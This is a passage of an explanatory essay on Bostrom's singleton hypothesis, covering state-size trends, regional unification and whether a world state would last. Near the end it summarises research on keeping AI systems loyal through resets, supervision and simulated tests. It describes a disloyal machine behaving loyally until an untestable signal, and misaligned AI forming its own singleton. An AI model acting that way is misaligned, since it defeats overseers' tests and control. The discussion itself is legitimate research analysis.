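The comparison exaggerates the decline, because neither empire was a single decision-making agency at its peak. Taagepera counts Canada and Australia as British until 1945, but by 1925 they ran most of their own affairs. Without them, the British Empire would have covered about 17 million square kilometres, hardly more than Russia does now. The Mongol total includes three khanates, in Russia, Persia and Central Asia, which had been autonomous for decades. The rest, centred on China and Mongolia, covered about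 11 million square kilometres.

By this stricter standard, the largest state on record was the Russian Empire of 1895, with 22.8 million square kilometres. The largest state's share of the land has since fallen only from 17 to 13 per cent. Area also overstates the power of most of these empires, because much of the land they added was steppe, desert or tundra.

### Whether societies grow more complex in the same way

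A society can become more organised without becoming larger. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, using Seshat, a database of hundreds of past societies in 30 places around the world. They combined 51 variables into nine measures of complexity: population, territory, the size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

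They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for the most variation between societies. That combination accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, compared with about 11 per cent if the nine measures had been unrelated. A society with a large population usually also had officials, written records and money, whichever continent it was on. Societies nearly always moved up this scale over time. *The two types of society*, a later analysis of the same database with a different statistical method, largely replicated the findings.

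Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, found that societies develop in a sequence that the single scale does not show. They first grow mainly in population and territory. At a certain size this growth slows, and writing, money and record-keeping improve instead. Once these are good enough, societies again grow mainly in size. Upper Egypt was near the first turning point around 3600 BC and near the second around 2100 BC. Between these points, societies developed quite differently, and several in the Americas grew large with little or no writing. The sequence suggests that a state's size depends on how much information it can handle, which fits Bostrom's expectation that better communication and AI would make a singleton easier to create.

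These studies are good evidence for Wright's claim that history has a direction, but they provide little evidence about how many powers will be left at the end. All nine measures apply to one society at a time, so a world of two hundred states, each with ministries, banks and libraries, would score high on most of them. The data also end around the middle of the last millennium, before anyone could have governed the whole world.

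*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a later Seshat study, tested 17 possible causes of the growth of societies in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. This gives war a larger role than explanations based on gains from cooperation would, and it is consistent with Carneiro's claim that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. The long record is therefore better evidence for union by force than for union by agreement. But the wars that enlarged states were fought between rivals, and such wars can just as well leave several large states as one.

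### Extending the curve to one

Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to the effective number of polities by area:

$$N = 1300\,e^{-0.0019t},$$

where $t$ is the year AD. On this curve, the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The curve for population gets there around 4300, and a version that makes both arrive together gives a date close to 4000. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, revised the dates to about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, another chapter of their book, consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000. They stress that these are projections and not predictions.

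Other writers have used much the same history to project very different dates for a world state. Taagepera mentions that Raoul Naroll, in 1967, gave one an even chance of forming by about 2200. Naroll assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. Taagepera also mentions an early projection by Carneiro that pointed to 2300. By 2005, Carneiro was calling the trend irresistible but thought a world state would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, if it happened at all.

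More fundamentally, any exponential decline in the number of polities eventually reaches one, however slow it is. Choosing that kind of curve therefore assumes a world state, and the data are used only to estimate its date. Suppose instead that the effective number will level off at ten. Adding ten to Taagepera's formula raises its value for the year 1000 from 194 to 204, and its value for today from 28 to 38. The historical figures differ from his curve by as much as a factor of ten, so they can't show which curve is right. The proportional difference between the curves becomes large only later. In the year 3000, his formula gives about 4 polities and the modified one about 14.

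A defender can reply that no one has shown why the number should stop at ten, and that people could have called any earlier level the natural limit. The defender can add that a singleton might form well before the effective number reached one. If one state held 70 per cent of the land and tiny states held the rest, the number would be about 2. That is a fair point about timing, but two equal powers would also give a value of 2, so the number alone can't distinguish a dominant state from a pair of rivals.

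The trend could also be due to chance. The first polities were about as small as a polity can be, so even random changes would have produced larger ones over time. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* provides some evidence against this explanation. It reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler, but that increases in complexity have been more common than decreases, as one would expect if something pushes societies toward complexity. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes an uneven pattern in which large polities rise and fall, with an occasional surge to a new size.

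#### Nobody left to absorb

Empires often set size records by taking land that was nearly empty or whose people had no state. States have now divided up all land except Antarctica, and Taagepera points out that any new record must come at another state's expense. Future growth would therefore be harder than most past growth.

The defender's best answer is that some conquerors did absorb strong states. The Mongols destroyed or absorbed nearly every major state of their time. Carneiro's theory also suggests that a full world favours union, because people who lose a war have nowhere to go, like the villagers in the valleys of Peru. But a nuclear state can still destroy the winner's cities after its own army has been beaten, which the villagers could not do. The objection therefore still gives a reason to expect political units to grow more slowly, unless some new technology makes strong states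 as easy to absorb as stateless peoples were.

Two conditions that accompanied past growth may also be ending. Faster messages may have made larger empires possible, but messages already cross the world almost instantly, so no comparable improvement is left on Earth. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the limit is now how much information a government can process, which can still improve a great deal. Population growth is slowing too. Nemčok and Taagepera observe in *World population boom and stall* that an earlier stall, about 2,000 years ago, came before political fragmentation and the collapse of empires, though one case is weak evidence that this will happen again.

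#### Only one history

Each century's political map is mostly the previous century's with a few changes, so five thousand years of data don't provide fifty independent observations. If the growth came mainly in three jumps, the record contains closer to three.

Defenders of the hypothesis can point out that the early stages of growth happened largely independently in different places. People in the Americas, who had almost no contact with Eurasia, also went from villages to chiefdoms to empires. By Taagepera's figures, the Inca state grew from about 5,000 square kilometres around 1250 to 2 million by 1527. The regularities in Seshat also hold across regions. These cases make it unlikely that the growth of states was a fluke of Eurasian history, but they don't cover the last step, from a few great powers to one. The nearest evidence for that step is what happened to regional systems of rival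 states.

#### No precedent for a world state

Assadi points out that, despite this trend, there has never been a world state. He compares this to biology, where larger and larger organisms have evolved but none has ever included all the others.

Every level of political organisation was unprecedented until it was first reached, so the weight of Assadi's observation depends on how long a world state has been possible. If something has not happened in $n$ trials, an old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that it will happen on the next trial at $1/(n+2)$. If all fifty centuries since the first states count as trials, the chance for the next century is about 2 per cent. If only the two centuries since shortly before the telegraph count, it is 25 per cent. The rule is too crude for either number to be a forecast, but it shows why the defender can accept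 Assadi's observation and give it little weight.

### How far the trend should move a forecast

This record is about as likely if the world is heading for a lasting plural order as if it is heading for a singleton. A world that was going to settle into five or ten great powers would have had nearly the same history so far, with villages giving way to chiefdoms and chiefdoms to empires. The retreat from the peaks of 1800 and 1925 fits a plural order slightly better. But the record does rule out the idea that people cannot organise themselves on a scale of more than a billion, and anyone who believed this should now think a singleton considerably more likely.

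For anyone else, the record should change the estimate only slightly. Suppose someone who didn't know this history would put the chance of a singleton at 40 per cent, and judges the record to be 1.2 times as likely if a singleton is coming as if one is not. Their estimate should rise to about 44 per cent. A ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 50 per cent. No one can measure the ratio, but 1.2 seems closer than 1.5, because a world that will have a singleton and one that won't differ mainly in a stage that has not happened yet.

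The trend also offers almost no support for a singleton in the next few centuries. If Taagepera's curve continues, even a brief world state is highly unlikely before about 2600, allowing for the full range of past variation. Anyone who expects one sooner has to argue that some new technology will break the pattern.

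## Whether past systems of rival states ended under one power

The last step in Bostrom's prediction, from a few great powers to one, has never happened worldwide, but it has happened within regions. In ancient China and the ancient Mediterranean, for example, states traded, allied and fought mainly with one another, under no higher authority, until one conquered all its serious rivals. How often such regional systems ended this way, and why, is the closest thing to a historical test of the singleton hypothesis.

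The comparison is imperfect because no region was completely closed. Rome ruled every shore of the Mediterranean but never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east or most of the German tribes to its north. It is also easy to draw a region's border around whatever an empire ended up ruling, which makes unification look more common than it was. For example, several dynasties united the Chinese system if its border is drawn at the Great Wall, but nobody ever united it if it includes Japan.

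### How often a balance held

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will block any power that threatens to dominate them all. Scholars developed it mainly from the experience of modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) applies it to other systems. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) contains eight case studies from the same project. They cover the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two studies), ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

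In these cases, one power repeatedly came to dominate. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, also found strong grounds for rejecting the idea that a balance of power is the normal condition of international politics.

However, Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mainly hierarchical once one power dominates most of it politically and militarily. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is much stricter, since it requires a single decision-making agency. Korea, for example, acknowledged Ming China's superiority but kept its own king and army. The studies therefore show that balances of power often fail, but not that singletons often form.

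One reason balancing failed is that states could not always tell which power was the most dangerous. Around 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon, and by about 146 BC it ruled Greece. In the Middle East, the Babylonians and the Medes appeared to balance successfully against Assyria when they destroyed its capital in 612 BC, but Persia had conquered them both by 539 BC.

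Weaker states also found it hard to copy a stronger state's methods, because reforms that strengthen a government usually take something away from powerful people in the country, who have good reason to resist.

A would-be conqueror also had difficulty turning each new province into a source of taxes and soldiers. Each victory made the next one easier if the province yielded more money and troops than it took to hold, and otherwise left the conqueror weaker. Kaufman and colleagues therefore pay close attention to administrative capacity, meaning how well a government can run the places it has conquered.

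They also consider whether new powers could enter the system. As an empire expands, it meets new neighbours, who may form states to resist it. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that modern Europe stayed divided because powers from its edges, such as Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined in against the strongest power in the middle.

### Qin and the reunifications of China

In the third century BC, Lü Buwei, chancellor of the Chinese state of Qin, asked why so few states were left. He believed there had been tens of thousands around 2200 BC and 3,000 around 1600 BC. Only a handful remained in his time, and soon after his death only one was left.

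Qin began as a fairly backward state on the western edge of the Chinese world, protected by mountains. In the fourth century BC, its minister Shang Yang registered land and households, conscripted farmers and promoted soldiers for success in battle. Rival states made similar reforms, so his reforms can't fully explain why Qin won.

The rivals also formed several alliances against Qin, but they had territorial disputes with one another, and Qin offered separate deals to members who would leave. It befriended distant states while attacking its neighbours, and bribed officials in rival courts. Victoria Hui, the political scientist who wrote the chapter on China in *The Balance of Power in World History*, emphasises that a conqueror can exploit whatever makes it hard for other states to unite against it. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a time. The last was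 Qi, on the far side of China, which had stayed out of the fighting and surrendered almost without resistance.

The Qin dynasty fell after only 15 years, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire, and China has broken up and reunited several times since. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count showing that China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years from 221 BC to 1911, or about 54 per cent of the time. If the yearly chances of reunification and breakup were each constant, this share would imply that a divided China was only about 15 per cent more likely to reunite in a given year than a united China was to break up.

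After the Han dynasty ended in AD 220, three kingdoms divided its territory. Wei held the northern plain, and Wu and Shu, in the south, allied against it. The two southern kingdoms held out only until the north recovered from years of civil war. Wei conquered Shu in 263, and the Jin dynasty, which replaced Wei, conquered Wu in 280. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think that weaker Chinese states often submitted to the strongest, or joined it, because no other region was rich enough to lead a lasting resistance.

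Motin (2024) examines the Three Kingdoms and two other historical systems with three great powers. One, in sixth-century China, ended in reunification in 589. The other was the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, divided among kingdoms founded by Alexander the Great's generals. Rome eventually took over the kingdoms' lands around the Mediterranean, but not the territory further east, most of which went to the Parthians. Motin sees today's world as a similar system, made up of China, Russia and the United States. All three earlier systems ended with one power in control, but three selected cases are too few to show how often this happens, and one of the winners, Rome, came from outside the system.

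### Why nobody reunited Europe

No one has ruled as much of Europe as the Roman Empire did since its western half collapsed in the fifth century. Charlemagne had conquered much of western Europe by 800, but his grandsons divided his empire in 843.

The Habsburg emperor Charles V came close to bringing Europe under one power in the sixteenth century, mostly through his ancestors' marriages. He inherited Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and large parts of Italy, but he ruled them as separate countries and never had enough resources to deal with all his enemies at once. France, the Ottoman Empire and the Protestant princes of Germany all fought him, and in 1536 the Catholic king of France allied with the Muslim sultan. When Charles abdicated, he divided his lands between his son and his brother. Coalitions that included Britain later defeated both Louis XIV and Napoleon.

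In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel gives several reasons why the Roman Empire was never rebuilt. The kings who replaced the Romans increasingly paid their soldiers in land instead of tax money. Local lords ended up controlling both the land and the troops, so a king who conquered a large territory had little power to govern it. Most of Europe was also far from the steppe, whose mounted armies gave Chinese governments a strong reason to organise on a large scale. Europe therefore had many states of roughly similar strength.

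The main disagreement with these explanations is over how much of the outcome was luck. Hui rejects the idea that China was destined to become a unified empire, and argues that Europe could easily have become one. China might have stayed divided if Qin's rivals had stayed united against it, and Europe might have unified if one of its kings had reformed his state as thoroughly as Shang Yang reformed Qin.

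Peter Turchin, who led several of the Seshat studies, thinks that Europe's division is unsurprising and that historians need to explain China's early and persistent unity instead. If China is the exception, its history is a poor guide to whether the world will come under one power.

### A simulation of states expanding over real terrain

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a computer model that can run the same history many times with different chance events. They used it to test the geographer Jared Diamond's claim that mountains, forests and an irregular coastline kept Europe divided. The historian Philip Hoffman had objected that China is much more mountainous than Europe. More than 37 per cent of modern China counts as mountainous, compared with little more than 10 per cent of Europe.

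The model divides the world's land, except Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. It begins in 1000 BC with every hexagon independent and runs to AD 1500 in steps of five years. In each step, a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and this is more likely where the farmland is good. If the two belong to different states, there is a war, which state $i$ wins against state $j$ with probability

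$$\frac{Y_i}{(Y_i+Y_j)(1+T)}.$$

Here $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ are the total farm output of the two states, and $T$ measures how much the terrain and climate hinder conquest. On flat land with a mild climate, $T$ is 0, and a state with twice its enemy's output wins two thirds of the time. On land more rugged than 90 per cent of hexagons, $T$ is at least 2. At $T = 2$, the same state wins 22 per cent of its wars against that enemy and loses 11 per cent, and the rest end in stalemate.

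The winner takes only the disputed hexagon. Border hexagons can also break away, more often in rough terrain and in states with long borders. Wars across the sea are rarer than wars on land, and a state can use only a third of its overseas resources in them.

The team ran the model 30 times and measured unification with the reciprocal of Taagepera's effective number of polities, which is 1 when a single state holds a whole region. The average for China passed 0.5 around AD 500 and was close to 1 by 1500. The average for Europe was about 0.2 in 1500, as if five equal states shared the continent.

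These results depend on where the mountains and the good farmland are. China's highest land is mostly in the south and west, so it does not divide the fertile northern plain. A state that united the plain had more resources than any other Chinese region could gather. Mountains and seas separate Spain, Italy, Britain and France. Europe's best land is spread among several such regions, so a number of medium-sized states developed at the same time.

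This may explain why Kaufman and colleagues found that geography had no consistent effect in their cases. They note that the Medes united mountainous Iran, while independent city-states flourished on the plains of Mesopotamia. If unification depends on whether one part of a region can overpower the others, the region's average ruggedness may be a poor predictor of it.

In another version of the model, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed every obstacle to conquest, including the sea. China still united first, but a few centuries later an empire from eastern Europe conquered the west. When they also made all land equally productive, the two regions united at about the same pace.

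They also started the model from the map of AD 250, when Rome still dominated Europe and China had split into three, and added random crises that could break states up. In these runs, no state restored the Roman Empire after it collapsed, while every collapse in China led to a new period of consolidation. China still ended up more unified than Europe even when Europe started with an empire the size of Charlemagne's and China started divided into seven.

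China was also unusual compared with other regions. In the simulations, a dominant state regularly appeared in northern India and in the Middle East without taking over the whole region, and Southeast Asia stayed even more divided than Europe.

The results are evidence against the view that luck explains why China united and Europe did not, because the outcome of every simulated war is random and China still united much faster than Europe. But they can't settle the argument with Hui, because the simulated states never form alliances, bribe ministers or reform their armies. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that adding strategy would strengthen their results, since alliances work best where several strong centres can lead them, but they have not tested this.

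The model also has some large errors. It produces nothing like the Mongol empire, and it originally predicted large states in sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. The results improved after the team adjusted the model for tropical disease, the slow spread of maize and other local conditions, but this improvement is weaker evidence for the model than a correct initial prediction would have been.

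### From a region to the whole world

The world today looks more like Europe than China. Its richest regions are far apart, several of them separated by oceans, and none has most of the world's resources. If the same reasoning applies on a global scale, several large powers should persist until one region gains an advantage like that of the northern Chinese plain. A decisive lead in technology could provide such an advantage.

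Technology could also make distance and terrain less important. The model's results without obstacles suggest that this would help a conqueror, but they are biased because the formula for secession multiplies the chance of breaking away by the difficulty of the terrain. Removing the obstacles therefore makes secession impossible, so conquests accumulate. In the real world, there might still be rebellions even if armies could go anywhere, and rebels might benefit from the new technology too.

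Nuclear weapons are a more serious difference from the past, because a state can use them even after its army has been beaten. A nuclear power might still lose a border district to a stronger neighbour, since few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it. The threat is much easier to believe when the state is about to disappear. Nuclear weapons therefore do most to prevent the conquests that would turn a few great powers into one.

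Nationalism makes conquered people harder to govern, because populations attached to their own identity rebel more often. The political scientist Robert Jackson argues that worldwide acceptance of national self-determination was critical to the break-up of the European colonial empires. But identities can change. Within a few generations of conquest, many of the peoples of Italy thought of themselves as Romans, and Qin's standard script later helped to hold China together. A world state that lasted long enough might gain similar loyalty, but it would first have to survive the period in which most of its subjects still wanted their old countries back.

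The world as a whole also has no outside powers, unless there are aliens or independent settlements in space. This could make unification harder, because some regions were united by outsiders, as Greece was by Rome and China was when the Mongols reunified it in 1279. It could also make unification easier, because Europe relied on powers at its edges to help defeat Napoleon and Hitler, and no outside power could join a war against a country that came close to ruling the world.

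If one country did come to rule the world, it could not lose territory to foreign invaders the way the Song dynasty lost northern China in 1127 to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria. A world state could still face revolts and civil wars, like those that ended Qin's rule and began several of China's later periods of division.

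## Whether a singleton would last

A world state would have no neighbours to invade it, but states have ended in other ways too. Rulers die and their successors change course, generals and subjects rebel, and a government may fail when circumstances change. A state may also decay until a shock it could once have survived destroys it. How long a singleton lasted would depend on how many of these dangers it escaped.

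### What ends large states

*AGI and Lock-in* gives examples of most of these dangers. Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreigners can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology can favour new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A rebellion may succeed because soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win even if the state's supporters stay loyal.

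Having no outside rivals may prolong a singleton's life less than one would expect. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model in which farming states grow until too many people compete for too few elite positions, and then collapse from within. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. All the largest empires collapsed from within, because few rivals were big enough to invade them, but they did not last proportionately longer than smaller states. The model assumes that every state is subject to this kind of collapse, so it can't show that large states must fall this way. But it illustrates how a state protected from invasion may survive only until it collapses from within.

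In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) modelled rebellion as a choice by factions within a state, which either accept their share of power or risk a damaging revolt. In their model, a little dissatisfaction usually does no harm, but enough political inequality can cause sudden collapse, so the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. They lacked precise data and checked the model by varying its assumptions. If they are right, a singleton's complete control would be a weakness as long as it relied on people who could change sides.

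### Hanson's argument from rot

In the *Overcoming Bias* post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a world government might decay even if nobody attacked it. Some systems, such as the Earth's biosphere and industries with many competing firms, keep accumulating innovations. Others become rigid with age, and he fears that global governance would too.

Software is his most detailed example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware in haphazard ways, so parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, and the program changes less. Reorganising the code can restore some flexibility for a time, but people almost always eventually discard a large system and write a new one.

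Empires rise and fall, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Legal systems grow more complicated and harder to change, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries with very few firms innovate less, and Hanson blames strict, globally coordinated regulation for the rising cost of nuclear power.

Hanson asks what distinguishes systems that renew themselves from those that decay, and whether keeping global institutions simple, with few parts that depend on one another, would be enough to prevent decay. He doesn't claim to know that a world government would decay.

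### How premodern states aged

Hanson later added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether states become more fragile with age. The study used survival analysis, which researchers also apply to human deaths and mechanical failures, to estimate the chance that a state of a given age will end soon. If that chance is the same at every age, old states are no more fragile than young ones.

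The team analysed 324 premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries, then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* explains that a person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much past 100, while a few states lasted for millennia. According to the website Resilience, the states dated from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and a check against 291 polities in the Seshat database gave similar results.

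Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense might explain the rising risk. On this view, a state brought down by a drought or an invasion had often already become fragile.

The result depends on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), who co-wrote the study, describes its data in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. An end date can mark a complete collapse or a change of government, such as Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that installed a new Chinese dynasty. Kemp also left out any state that could not function without a charismatic ruler. This probably excludes some conquests that collapsed when their founder died, which would make young states look more durable than they were.

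Another bias works in the opposite direction. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones end early and the old states that remain are mostly sturdy. The average risk could then level off even if each state kept getting more fragile. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman, which Kemp summarises, found no ageing among 42 ancient empires. The newer sample is much larger, so it provides better evidence for ageing, but that evidence is far from conclusive.

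A singleton's yearly risk of ending could be much too high for it to last, even if that risk did not rise with age. Suppose that a state's risk levels off at 0.5 per cent a year (an invented figure). From then on, the state would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving another 1,000 years. To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a singleton would need an average risk of about one in 20 million a year, roughly 100,000 times lower. A permanent singleton would have to be far safer than any government so far has been, even at its most stable.

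### Decay with and without competitors

Hanson's examples support different predictions. Software, firms and empires decayed even though they had competitors, but competition allowed newer ones to replace them. Industries with only a few firms stagnated partly because they had too little competition. A singleton might both grow rigid, like an old program, and have no rival to replace it or push it to improve.

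Decay is a good reason to expect a singleton to stagnate, but a weaker reason to expect it to end. People discard an old computer program when they have a better one, but without an alternative they might keep using it indefinitely. Hanson himself cites evidence that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. Decay would end a singleton only if it weakened the government more than it weakened everyone who might overthrow it.

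The survival study would be more informative if it showed why old states fell. A singleton would escape the danger if they fell because younger neighbours overtook them, but not if inequality and exhausted soil turned their subjects against them. Kemp lists the reasons for each state's end among the information he still hopes to add.

A singleton might slow its own decay by encouraging internal competition. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. One region could try a new school system, and others could copy it if it worked. Governments already do something similar when they let firms compete. But a region might become rich enough to want independence, and a singleton that feared this might suppress the experiments meant to slow its decay.

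In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson argues that how long a world government lasts would depend on its competence. He says existing forms of government seem to work worse at larger scales, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. One that used futarchy, his betting-market system, might last much longer. If its goal were to preserve itself and keep residents content, it could prevent rivals from arising while cultural change shrank the population "comfortably toward extinction".

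### Totalitarian states without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the most oppressive kind of world government might be very durable. He observed on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Germany's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving to a market economy after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes must be brief, or whether future rulers could learn from these failures.

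He thinks a totalitarian state can last only if each leader hands power to someone who shares the same commitment. But a state with freer and richer neighbours must let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. Those who see how much better life is elsewhere may lose faith in their own system. A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because it would have no competitors to keep up with and there would be no better life elsewhere for its leaders to see. It also could not lose a war to a foreign power.

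Technology might solve the remaining problem of choosing a successor. A leader who did not age would seldom need one. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime could also use lie detectors to remove candidates who only pretended to believe.

Even a dictator who did not age would remain at risk of being overthrown or killed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have kept power only four years longer without ageing. Most would presumably have fallen for some other reason soon afterwards. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman rulers died violently.

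Another objection, from a reader of Caplan's post, is that despots often justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. It could invent an internal enemy, but it would still lose one reason people tolerate an oppressive ruler.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers "perpetual" totalitarianism much less likely, because it expects most long-lasting regimes to end eventually, but it gives no figure. The two views may be compatible, since a regime with an even chance of surviving each thousand years would have only about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten thousand.

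### How machines could preserve a government's goals

In Caplan's argument, a world state still depends on people, who might betray it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could replace those people with AGI systems and pursue the same goals for millions of years.

To last, a singleton would first need a precise record of its goals. A written record would be a poor one because it can't cover questions its writers never considered. Nobody can find out, for example, what the Bible's authors would have thought about a new technology. The singleton could instead store whole minds, either digital copies of its founders or AGI systems that had studied the founders' wishes in detail. When a difficult case came up, it could start one of these minds from its original state and ask for a judgment.

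It would then have to protect the record from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each of $n$ copies of a digit (with $n$ odd) has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, this probability is about one in 3,400 for three copies and one in 2 billion for eleven. The institution would also have to repair damaged copies before more errors accumulated. It would keep some copies far away from the others, because a meteor could destroy every copy in one building. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase the goals completely.

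Machines acting on a perfect record might still not stay loyal, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might alter their goals. The institution could return most of them to a tested state after each task. Those that needed long experience could work under supervisors that had learned less and so had less opportunity to change. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order, and check whether the order alone made them disagree.

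The institution could also test its machines in simulated crises. But a disloyal machine might behave loyally until it saw a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the solution to a very hard mathematical problem. To catch such a machine, the testers would need to understand how it works internally, or supervise it whenever something unfamiliar happened. As a last resort, the institution could ban research and philosophical arguments that might change its machines' minds, or stop technological progress.

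Finally, loyal machines would do every job on which the institution's survival depended, including policing and producing energy, so neither strikes nor a military coup could bring it down. In the most extreme version, a separate machine would watch each person at all times. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space.

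Natural disasters should be manageable too. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance per century that one will kill everyone or end civilisation for good. If that risk stayed the same, the chance within a million years would be about 63 per cent. But the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do much of their damage by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines running on nuclear power would not need crops.

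This argument depends on several conditions. The institution must already have overwhelming economic and military power, and its builders must know how to give an AGI the goals they intend. It must not meet a hostile alien civilisation or run out of usable resources. The authors are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could avoid many sources of change by accepting complete stagnation. They give at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

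### How likely anyone is to use these methods

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people this century will probably gain much greater control over the distant future, and that some will probably try to use it. He also describes ways to make a regime last that do not rely on constant surveillance. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A later ruler might design citizens who sincerely supported the regime and would never rebel. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their political or religious beliefs.

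Rulers who lived longer would have a stronger motive to hold on to power, since they could expect to enjoy it themselves instead of leaving it to their heirs. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions a more defensive motive. If machines greatly sped up technological and political change, a single year could bring so much upheaval that rulers might need very stable institutions just to live out their natural lifespans.

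MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance here measures how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are. A fall of a third could mean a one in three chance that this century settles everything that matters and a two in three chance that it settles nothing. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But his estimate also covers outcomes with several secure powers, so it doesn't measure how likely a permanent singleton is.

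### Failed alignment, changes of mind and the end of the universe

The case for permanence relies on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this would be easier for an institution with no competitors, because its AI systems would not have to be smarter than people and it would have a long time to examine them. That is plausible once the institution is secure, but a government racing to take power might have to rely on AI systems it did not yet understand.

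If alignment failed, AI systems whose goals nobody chose might come to rule, and they could form a singleton of their own. That singleton might not last, because an AI that built new versions of itself would also have to solve the alignment problem to keep them loyal.

Finnveden and his co-authors allow that even if people could create a permanent institution, almost nobody may choose to build one whose goals they could never revise. Founders might instead protect only a few rules and let voters change everything else. They might also instruct the institution to shut down under certain conditions, and a machine that followed its instructions perfectly would then shut itself down.

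A singleton that was free to reconsider would be less frightening, but also less likely to be permanent. MacAskill notes that even a dictator might later cede power. A democratic singleton could also vote to divide the world into independent states. If each 30-year generation had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the singleton would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

Dissolving safely could be difficult, though. The new states might fight, or one of them might conquer the rest. A departing government could leave machines behind to prevent this, but those machines might themselves be a singleton, like a powerful enough treaty bot.

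The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) argues that a singleton could not have the first power in Bostrom's definition, to prevent all threats to its own existence. It uses the term "universal inevitable threat" for anything that would destroy every possible agency whatever it did. One likely example is the heat death of the universe, a final state in which nothing could process information. The argument refutes a literal reading of the definition and the idea that a singleton could last forever. But the heat death would not put a rival in charge, and a singleton that lasted until then would have ruled for as long as any agency could.

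### Which changes would end a singleton

The singleton hypothesis requires only that a singleton forms. The stronger claim that the world will then stay united requires that some single agency always holds supreme power, even if the rulers, laws and values change.

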